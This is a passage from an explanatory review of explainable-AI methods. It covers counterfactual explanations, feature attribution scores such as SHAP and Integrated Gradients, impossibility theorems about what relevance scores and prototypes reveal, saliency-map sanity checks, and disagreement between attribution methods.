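The guarantees were weaker for neural networks. Only 17 per cent of the features were free to vary, and in 22 per cent of cases the guarantee covered only the new input. These networks had at most 1,121 parameters and 60 input features, so the results provide little evidence about image classifiers with 150,000 inputs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Guarantees are all or nothing. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, replace them with two rates, which put both kinds of explanation on a common scale:

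$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{decision flips} \mid \text{only } x_j \text{ changes})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{decision stays} \mid x_j \text{ stays, the rest vary})$$

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) offers a broader framework that allows logical, probabilistic and causal versions of the two concepts.

The rates distinguish A from B. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, each feature of A has a necessity and a sufficiency of 50 per cent, while each feature of B has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 100 per cent.

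C and D are harder to tell apart. In both models, $x_2$ has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 83 per cent, even though D does not use it. D's figure is high because D outputs "yes" for 83 per cent of all inputs. C does so for only 50 per cent, so keeping $x_2$ at 1 makes a difference in C. A sufficiency rate therefore means little unless compared with the model's overall rate of "yes".

Mothilal and Tan argue that counterfactuals mainly reflect necessity, while LIME and SHAP are closer to sufficiency. For Shapley values, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites a result that each term in the formula measures a feature's sufficiency relative to one subset of the other features, if $v(S)$ is the expected output given the features in $S$. But the score averages these terms, so features that differ in sufficiency can get the same score. Each feature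 scores one half in both A and B, although either feature alone gives the full output in B and neither alone gives any in A.

To measure the rates in practice, Mothilal and Tan used counterfactual searches that could change only the chosen feature when testing necessity and only the other features when testing sufficiency. They used Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals at once, on 200 test records from each of three datasets about income or credit.

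Changing only a feature that LIME or SHAP ranked among the highest often failed to produce a counterfactual. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing just one of the top three produced a counterfactual less than half the time, and often less than 30 per cent of the time. Changing the other 17 features together almost always produced one. Holding a top feature fixed hardly ever prevented a counterfactual, so measured sufficiency was close to zero. The main exception was a loan dataset with one dominant feature, the grade the lender had assigned to each loan. Changing this grade alone was almost always enough to find one counterfactual.

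These results are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they seem. A search that can change seventeen features has far more options than one that can change a single feature, as Mothilal and Tan partly acknowledge. The search also needs only one successful change, so it can find a counterfactual even if the decision would stay the same in nearly all other cases. Sufficiency can therefore be near zero in this test but high under the formula above. The results do show that changing a feature with a high relevance score won't necessarily change the decision.

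### Relevance scores from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also produce relevance scores directly. Mothilal and Tan generate several counterfactuals for one input and score each feature by the share in which it changed. These scores are easy to understand, but they depend on the choices made in the search. For C and D, a search for the smallest counterfactual by Manhattan distance would give $x_2$ a score of 0 in both models.

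On the German credit data, scores from DiCE had a correlation of less than 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP. LIME ranked the two features that DiCE changed most 13th and 18th. DiCE rewards variety, so it changes minor features more often than a plain search for the nearest counterfactual would. Scores from Wachter and colleagues' method, which has no such reward, agreed moderately with those from LIME and SHAP.

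The differences were larger for a neural network that predicted hospital admissions from 222 features. LIME suggested that patients' complaints mattered more than demographic features, which could reassure someone checking for discrimination. SHAP and the counterfactual scores both gave demographic features more weight. But the LIME and SHAP scores were also almost uncorrelated, so the disagreement wasn't simply between attribution and counterfactuals.

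### Using a counterfactual as the baseline

A counterfactual can serve as the baseline that attribution needs. A zebra photograph, for example, is then compared with an image of a sorrel horse in the same surroundings instead of a black image. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) adapt several attribution methods in this way in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. For Integrated Gradients, the counterfactual replaces the baseline in the usual formula, so pixels that are the same in both images score zero.

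This separates A from B. A gets (0.5, 0) with the counterfactual that lowers $x_1$, and B gets (0.25, 0.25) because its counterfactual lowers both features. This does not separate C from D, which both get (0.5, 0) because their shared counterfactual leaves $x_2$ unchanged. A feature can get a nonzero score only if the generator happened to change it.

Eckstein and colleagues generated the counterfactuals with GANs that translate images from one class to another, and kept only those that the classifier assigned to the new class with a probability of at least 80 per cent. To test a heat map, they copied the region it scored highest from the photograph into the counterfactual and measured how far the original class's probability recovered. They repeated this for regions of many sizes. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a small region restores the original class.

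They used four datasets. One contains handwritten digits and another electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, labelled by the chemical messenger they release. The other two are artificial. In one, the classifier has to tell whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in the other, which of three shapes is missing. The table shows the scores for Integrated Gradients with its usual all-zero baseline and with the counterfactual. "Pixel difference" marks where the two images differ, without using the classifier.

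| Dataset | Zero baseline | Counterfactual baseline | Pixel difference | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Missing shape | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual baseline did better every time, but the test favours it. Copying a region has no effect where the two images are identical, and only the methods with a counterfactual baseline can take that into account. On three of the four datasets, the pixel difference did just as well or slightly better, so most of the improvement there came from the counterfactual. Attribution clearly helped only on the synapse dataset, where the GAN probably made more changes that didn't affect the classifier's output.

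The hybrid also inherits the GAN's problems. Each pair of classes needs its own GAN, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 499,500 of them. The two classes must look fairly similar, and images that the GAN fails to convert get no explanation.

### QuAC and the fruit fly synapses

The successor to this method, QuAC (quantitative attribution with counterfactuals), uses attribution to clean up the counterfactual, as Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* describes. A single generator, StarGAN, translates between all the classes, but it sometimes makes unnecessary changes, for example to a cell membrane. QuAC scores all the changes with attribution and tries 100 thresholds to find a small region with a large effect on the classifier. It then copies only this region of the generated image into the original. The resulting counterfactual is closer to the original, and QuAC also measures how much the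 remaining changes affect the classifier.

The researchers needed such a method because nobody knew how their synapse classifier worked. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that people can't reliably tell from these images which chemical messenger a synapse releases, so the classifier might have been relying on something irrelevant. The classifier also labelled the synapses of Kenyon cells, neurons involved in smell, as releasing dopamine, although they are known to release acetylcholine.

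Heat maps from different attribution methods marked different regions, and sometimes the whole synapse, but didn't show what about a region was important. The generated images showed changes in features such as the length of the synaptic cleft, the gap between two neurons.

The researchers then used QuAC to turn Kenyon cell synapses from "dopamine" into "acetylcholine" and annotated 100 high-scoring results. Three of the common changes also separated the two classes in images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The researchers concluded that Kenyon cell synapses do look more like the dopamine synapses in the training data. This seems plausible, and it led to the hypothesis that a longer cleft should go with more receiving neurons, which biologists can test by counting those neurons in a map of the fly's brain. But people still had to name the changes by eye, and they looked only at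 the highest-scoring examples. The clean-up also wouldn't remove an artefact of the generator that affects the classifier.

### One latent search for both

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, get both kinds of explanation from one search. They produce a counterfactual by following the classifier's gradient through an image's latent code instead of its pixels. They then use a second dataset that labels visual attributes to score how much each attribute changed.

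These scores address a weakness of heat maps by identifying a property, such as a smile, instead of marking the mouth. But they only cover labelled attributes. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples on faces, the counterfactual changed the hair length, but the scores didn't reflect this because the dataset had no label for it. The method also depends on how well the latent code can reproduce the original photograph. Goldwasser and Hooker demonstrated it on handwritten digits and faces but didn't compare it widely with other methods.

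### Filling removed regions with generated content

A generator can also improve methods that remove features. Covering a zebra's flank with a grey patch creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the classifier may react to the patch itself. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) instead fills the gap with content that a GAN generates from the surrounding pixels.

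Their method, FIDO, can search for the smallest region whose replacement removes the class, or the smallest region that preserves the class when the GAN replaces everything else. These regions roughly correspond to flipping and guaranteeing sets, respectively. FIDO learns a probability of keeping each pixel by trying many random masks, and these probabilities form the heat map.

Chang and colleagues preferred to look for regions that preserve the class, because regions that removed the class contained more artefacts. They suspect that removing the class is too easy. An ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes, and a change that raises the score of any of them is enough, which is the same freedom that produces adversarial examples.

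One test crops the image to the marked region, enlarges the crop and rewards small regions that the classifier still recognises. Lower scores are better, and FIDO scored −0.02, against 0.08 for the next best method and 0.43 for Grad-CAM. But when the task was to draw a box around the object, FIDO had an error rate of 57.0 per cent, against 41.9 per cent for Grad-CAM and 46.9 per cent for a fixed box in the centre of every image. Chang and colleagues expected this, because FIDO marks only what the classifier needs and not the whole object. Sometimes it also marks the surroundings, such as the net around a fish.

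FIDO depends on the quality of the GAN, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. A very good GAN could cause a different problem. If the zebra's head is visible, the GAN may fill the gap with a striped body, and the classifier still predicts "zebra". The head then appears to be enough for the decision, even if the classifier relies on the stripes.

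## What can relevance scores fail to reveal about a model?

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns £40,000, and an attribution method gives income a relevance score of +5 points against a baseline of £20,000. Such a score can be no better than a guess at whether earning a little more would help, although many applicants would conclude from it that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this for a large class of attribution methods in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Models A and B are a small example of the problem, because they have equal relevance scores but different changes reverse their decisions.

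### One score, opposite behaviour

A feature can have the same relevance score in two models that respond differently when it changes. Suppose two models each add up separate points for each feature, and an applicant earns £40,000, compared with a baseline of £20,000. The first model adds 0.25 points for every £1,000 of income, so the £20,000 above the baseline contributes 5 points. The second adds 0.5 points per £1,000 up to £35,000 and subtracts 0.5 points per £1,000 above that, so income also contributes 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give income a score of 5 in both models, because in models of this kind they compare a feature's points at the input with its points at the baseline. But a £1,000 pay rise would raise the applicant's total by 0.25 points in the first model and lower it by 0.5 points in the second.

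The number 5 isn't special. If the second model adds $s$ points per £1,000 below £35,000 and stays the same above it, the relevance score of income is

$$15s - 2.5$$

With $s = -0.5$ the score is −10, and other values of $s$ can produce any other score without changing the model's behaviour around £40,000. The main idea of the proof is that any behaviour near the input is compatible with any relevance score.

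Bilodeau and colleagues state the user's question as a hypothesis test. Under one hypothesis, a small raise increases the applicant's points, and under the other it doesn't. The user sees the relevance scores and applies some rule to choose between the hypotheses, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "increases" when that is true, and specificity is the probability that it answers "doesn't" when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Both of the bank's models produce the same score, so the rule answers "increases" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1-p$ for the second. Therefore

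$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "increases" 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, under two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include functions that bend in this way, as the class of neural networks easily does. Second, the question must concern the model's behaviour near the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood, so that the function can bend between the two. The same reasoning applies when a user wants to find recourse or check whether the model depends on a spurious feature.

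The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity doesn't help an attribution method with this question. Integrated Gradients satisfies both, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Defenders of relevance scores could make a better case from their own view that a score only has meaning relative to a baseline. On that view, the score of 5 correctly measures how much an income of £40,000 contributed compared with one of £20,000, and it was never meant to predict the effect of a raise. This is true, but it concedes most of the critics' point, since the applicant is likely to care about the effect of a raise.

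### How trained networks behave

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks, on tabular data and images, because a theorem about the least favourable model might not matter much in practice. Few banks, for example, would knowingly use a model that penalises incomes above £35,000. Inferences about the trained networks' behaviour were close to chance when based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients did better on some of the tabular tasks.

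Plain gradients succeed at predicting what a small change to the input would do. In a saturated model, a small change has almost no effect, so a near-zero gradient is correct. Integrated Gradients, which was designed to fix saturation, averages that gradient with gradients from distant inputs, and this makes the prediction worse.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also shows that a user who knows what they want to find out about a model can do so by repeatedly changing the relevant features and recording the output. A handful of queries would be enough for one applicant's income, but the number of combinations to try rises exponentially with the number of features. Even with two possible values per pixel, ten pixels have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so nobody can examine a whole photograph this way. A counterfactual search also queries the model but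 needs less computation, because it follows the gradient to one promising input and checks the model's decision there.

Three kinds of case escape the theorem:

- If the model is close to linear, it behaves near the input as it does everywhere else, so a feature's score does indicate what a small change would do.
- If the question is about infinitesimal changes, the gradient answers it by definition.
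- If the user has extra knowledge about the model, this may rule out the misleading alternatives. For example, if the bank has forced its model never to deduct points for higher income, the second model above is impossible.

The first and third cases do occur, but they are somewhat unhelpful because people mostly want explanations for complicated models they know little about. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post, compares the situation with the search for guarantees in clustering, the automatic sorting of data into groups. Those guarantees required such strong assumptions that anyone could have seen the clusters by looking at the data.

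### Baselines and features without influence

The second bank model also shows how much a relevance score can depend on the baseline. Measured against an income of £20,000, the applicant's income scores 5. Against £30,000 it scores 0, because the model adds 2.5 points between £30,000 and £35,000 and then subtracts them above that. Against £35,000 it scores −2.5. So the same income can count in the applicant's favour, against them or not at all, and all three scores are correct. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise warns that a relevant feature can become less relevant or irrelevant under another baseline.

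Sarpong and Commey respond with a ten-item checklist of what studies should report alongside relevance scores, including the assumptions behind the scores. This would be a clear improvement, because a reader who sees "+5 compared with £20,000" is less likely to be misled than one who sees only "+5". But the reader still has to decide whether £20,000 was a sensible comparison.

Shapley values have a stranger problem. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they can give more importance to features that have no influence on a prediction than to the features that have the most. A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show how:

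| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose that, for the input (1, 1), SHAP replaces missing features with 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so only $x_1$ seems to matter. The average output over all four inputs is 1.5. Adding $x_1$ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and adding it second raises it from 0.5 to 1. These effects cancel, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0. Adding $x_2$ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is −0.5.

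Each of these steps is correct. Someone who doesn't know $x_1$ learns something about the output from $x_2$. But the applicant's $x_1$ is known, and a user who reads the two scores will look at the wrong feature. Using a fixed baseline of (0, 0) doesn't correct the ranking, since $x_1$ then gets −1 and $x_2$ gets −2. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* traces the fault to the theory of SHAP rather than the software, and asks whether a different definition of Shapley values for models could avoid it.

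### Recourse and robustness

An applicant who wants a different decision needs an explanation to point to a change that would work. It also seems fair for nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proved that no attribution method can guarantee both.

Relevance scores can be treated as a direction in which to change the input. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever the user could reach a good enough outcome by changing the input within a given distance, the scores point towards such an outcome. If several directions work, any of them is acceptable, and the length of the score vector doesn't matter. A method is robust if its scores change continuously with the input.

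The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows the conflict. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2. At $x = -1$ the user has to move left, because moving right takes $x$ no further than 1, where the output is the same. The score must therefore be negative. At $x = 1$ the user has to move right, so the score must be positive. A score that changes continuously from negative to positive is zero somewhere in between, and there it indicates no direction, even though moving in at least one direction would work.

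Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave all pixels the same tiny negative score, and LIME, with the person and background marked by hand, gave them all the same large positive one. The user could have fixed the picture by darkening the background. None of these maps would have helped, because making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

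The theorem also covers counterfactuals, because the difference between a counterfactual and the original input is a list of changes, one per feature. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it, an applicant just left of the centre is told to move left, while their neighbour just right of the centre is told to move right.

The two kinds of explanation fail in different ways, though. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if recourse is possible, but it isn't robust. Both neighbours in the circle get advice that works, even though the advice is very different. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are always continuous in Fokkema and colleagues' examples, but they leave some users without workable advice. Fokkema and colleagues consider recourse more important than robustness when the two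 conflict, which seems right for someone who has just been refused a loan.

One way around the theorem is to have accepted inputs that form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest counterfactual is then unique and changes smoothly. Linear models satisfy this condition, but most neural networks don't. A more practical option is to show the user all the directions that work, or at least several, which is similar to Wachter and colleagues' suggestion to offer more than one counterfactual.

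The theorem of Fokkema and colleagues covers more attribution methods than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it doesn't require completeness, but it proves less about each. It shows only that a robust method must fail for some inputs to some models. Fokkema and colleagues expect such models to be common, since adding a single squared feature to a linear model can be enough to produce one.

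### Correlated features

People often use relevance scores to rank features, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP scores over many records. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no such ranking can have all of the following properties:

- It is faithful, which means that it matches the importance of the features in the model at hand.
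- It is stable, which means that retraining the model doesn't change it.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of relevance scores.

The proof starts with two features that carry much the same information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another run with a different random seed produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking is either wrong about one of the models or ranks the features as tied, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

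In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable feature rankings. When two features are equally informative, their order can flip in up to half of all retrainings. This has legal consequences in the United States, where the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant could depend on a random seed.

The size of the distortion depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, the feature that the first tree happens to pick absorbs most of the shared information. Caraker and colleagues estimate that its importance exceeds that of its twin by a factor of

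$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.8, the favoured feature looks 2.8 times as important. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

One remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the importance scores, which reduces flips to below 1 per cent and shows ties between interchangeable features. The number of models needed rises with the square of the noise. If the scores of two features vary between training runs by five times the true gap between them, 68 models are needed.

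Caraker and colleagues stress that they aren't criticising SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. If two models rely on different features, their rankings should differ, and a flip is then information about the training process, not an error in the explanation. But a bank that decides with one model and explains its decisions with a ranking averaged over 25 is telling applicants mostly about models that had no part in those decisions. Averaging is better suited to researchers who want to learn which features carry information in the data.

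The same distinction applies to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help the model cancel noise. Suppose a scan reading is the sum of tissue density and the brightness of the scanner lamp, and a second sensor records the lamp alone. The best model subtracts the lamp reading from the scan reading. If the scan reads 7, the lamp reads 3 and the baseline is zero, the lamp gets a relevance score of −3, although its brightness carries no information about the patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP and counterfactuals among the methods that give importance to such variables. Its criticism is fair if a doctor takes the score to mean that the lamp is a sign of disease, but the score is correct as a description of the model, which uses the lamp reading.

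### Heat maps of scrambled networks

The problems so far arise even when a method computes exactly what it should. For images, a heat map may also not depend on the trained network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A useful heat map should differ considerably in both comparisons.

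Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. It is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no trained model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may think the network has recognised the bird.

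When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input remained similar to the originals, and the shape of the bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. When they took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit shows up even if the network is random. Someone inspecting the map by eye could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

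*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the images confound these tests. If a picture contains only one digit, a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. The similarity then doesn't prove that the method ignores the model. The paper's experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label one or the other. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

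The objection weakens the case against particular methods, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks* accepts that a map can't explain a model it doesn't depend on. The choice of measure also matters. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that, for some methods, a numerical comparison could tell the trained and random networks apart when people could see little difference between the maps.

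Passing these tests shows little, because a method that returned different random noise for every network would also produce maps that change with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods. The tests also don't cover deliberate manipulation, which can change a heat map almost at will while hardly affecting the prediction.

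### When methods disagree

Most people who use these methods discover their limits when two methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with attribution. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial where one method scored a past bankruptcy as contributing to the denial and another scored it as evidence against denial.

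Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that scores from different methods aren't comparable, so the interviewees didn't mind that the numbers differed. They cared about differences in the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so if two lists of five share three features, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both.

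They then compared six attribution methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across all types of model and data. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of responses described either resolving disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them.

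Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes no sense, because they compute different quantities. This explains the disagreement well but does little to help the person with the loan denial. Unless they know which quantity they need, they can pick the method whose answer they prefer.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests changing the model instead, by making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective. The developer can choose how much agreement to aim for. This might help if it leads to simpler models, on which different methods give similar results. But agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is informative. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on both of the bank's models, yet the applicant can't learn from either method whether to ask for a raise.

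## What can generated inputs fail to reveal about a model?

A class prototype shows where a class score is highest, but very different functions can peak at the same input. Suppose two models each take an image's stripiness, from 0 to 1, and return a zebra score from 0 to 1. The first model's score reaches 0.99 at a stripiness of 0.1, then rises slowly to 1. The second model's score is still only 0.01 at a stripiness of 0.9, then rises steeply to 1. Both models have the same prototype, a fully striped image, and the same lowest-scoring input, a plain one. For a half-striped image, the first returns about 0.99 and the second about 0.01. Someone who knows only the two extremes can do no better than guess 0.5, which is off by about 0.49 for either model.

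Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that this problem is general. They grant the user more than a real search delivers, namely the exact inputs with the highest and lowest output, and the outputs themselves. The user may then apply any rule at all to predict the output for other inputs. For every rule, some neural network fits everything the user knows, and yet the prediction for some input misses by at least half the range of the outputs:

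$$\max_x\,\big|f(x)-\hat f(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true output and $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction. A user who always guesses the midpoint is never off by more than this, so the prototype does not improve the user's guaranteed accuracy.

Stronger assumptions about the function help surprisingly little. "No" in the table means that no rule comes with a guarantee.

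| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its value, even roughly? | Can the user tell whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its errors | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
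| It is monotonic (it never reverses direction) | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several features | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one feature | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The table includes weighted sums, even though they are the easiest case for attribution. The models $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both peak at (1, 1) and are lowest at (0, 0), so inputs generated to maximize or minimize the output would be the same for both. But for the input (1, 0), the first model returns 0.9 and the second returns 0.1. Relevance scores at (1, 1) would distinguish them.

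This failure depends on how the search limits the input. Geirhos and colleagues let each feature range from 0 to 1. If they had instead used Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on squared pixel values, the prototype of a weighted sum would be proportional to its weights, so it would distinguish the two models. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, so the penalty doesn't solve the problem in the same way.

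### How a network processes its own prototypes

The theorem only rules out a guarantee, and a trained classifier could behave much better than the worst function of its type. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They generated images for its classes with the method from *Feature Visualization*, fed them back into the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those that photographs cause. A score of 1 means the activations for a generated image and a photograph of its class are as similar as those for two photographs of that class, and 0 means they are only as similar as those for photographs of two different classes.

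The similarity was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a generated "cat" resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in simple features such as edges, but they expected agreement in the layers that respond to more complex patterns. They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

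That conclusion may not hold for all prototypes. In Tagade and Rumbelow's similar test, prototypes made with larger random transformations did about as well as photographs and much better than one made with the older method, so the failure probably comes partly from how the prototypes were made. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, since an image could activate the right units and still mislead a viewer.

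A developer who wants to deceive an auditor can alter a network so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its decisions on photographs hardly change.

Defenders can reply that nobody should use a prototype as proof. *Feature Visualization* warned that the technique would never be enough on its own, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend it for exploration, alongside real images. Tagade and Rumbelow used it this way when they got their prediction about mortarboards from a prototype and then tested it on photographs. This defence seems right, but it limits prototypes to suggesting hypotheses, with the evidence coming from tests on photographs.

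### The highest activation and the clearest picture

Searching for the highest activation may also miss the most informative picture. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts brain scans from images and video. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, the optimised image reached a predicted activation of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face and 0.04 for a drawing of one. The optimised image contained facial features but was clearly not a better picture of a face than the photograph.

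Bladon and Bent ran each search five times from different random starts, and the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The clearest face they obtained, which they placed in their published grid by hand, did not have the highest activation either. Adding colour made this mismatch between activation and appearance easier to see. It tripled the number of values the search could adjust and hardly changed the activation, but it covered the face with a pink and teal tint and fine texture.

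One recommendation is to choose representative images by eye from several runs. This makes the results more readable, but a person who expects a face will tend to choose the most face-like image. An image can also fail to show what distinguishes its target. The image generated for visual area V3 activated neighbouring V4 more strongly than V3 itself (0.25 against 0.18), although the search penalised activity outside V3.

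The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing, and the model is not a classifier. The result still agrees with Szokalski and Modrzejewski's finding that optimised images drove a feature in an image generator far beyond its normal range.

### What a generator adds and what it hides

A counterfactual avoids some of these problems because it starts from an actual photograph and ends at an input for which the program has checked the decision. Its weak point is the generative prior. Suppose a classifier labels an animal "horse" if it has a brown coat or the picture has a copyright tag. A generator that has never seen such tags will turn a zebra into a brown horse, so the user never learns about the tag. The generator may also make the grass greener, even though the classifier ignores grass, because the horses in its own training data stood in greener fields.

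Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generative methods explain one black box with another. They warn that a very realistic image may obscure the evidence the classifier used. Some methods add a third model, such as the robust classifier whose gradients Augustin and colleagues use. Luu and colleagues avoid the third model by pruning the gradient of the classifier being explained, but they still need a generator.

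Kelly and colleagues do without a generator altogether. For a scan that the classifier considers healthy, their program works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier considers diseased.
2. Look up a small set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the diagnosis when a fixed value covers the rest.
3. Choose a small patch of the healthy scan and move its pixel values step by step towards the values in that set.
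4. Stop when the diagnosis flips. If it doesn't flip, try a larger patch.

The test used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin. It measured the distance between each original and its generated counterpart with LPIPS, which compares images by their visual features. Within a limit of 0.25, the better of two versions of the method changed the classifier's prediction for 85 per cent of the brain scans, and within a limit of 0.48 it did so for 67 per cent of the skin images. A GAN also changed the prediction for most of the brain scans, but its images differed greatly from the originals and were much more similar to one another than the original scans were. This suggests that the GAN had learned one standard transformation and applied it to every scan.

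With looser limits, the GAN and a diffusion model flipped the classifier's decision on more of the skin images than Kelly and colleagues' method did. Smaller changes also score better on the test, and invisible adversarial changes would score best on that criterion. Kelly and colleagues accept changes that look nothing like a disease because these expose a flaw in the classifier. But a doctor who sees a slightly altered patch may not know what the flaw is. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested the pictures with clinicians.

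### Faithful and plausible counterfactuals

Every valid counterfactual gets the wanted decision, so validity can't show which one best represents the model. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show three ways to turn a handwritten 9 into an image that the classifier labels a 7 with high confidence. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost identical to the 9. A method that minimises the classifier's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of an autoencoder, returned the most convincing 7.

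Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could come from the real data for the wanted class, and faithful if it could come from the distribution that the classifier itself implies:

$$p_\theta(x \mid y^+) \propto e^{S_{y^+}(x)}$$

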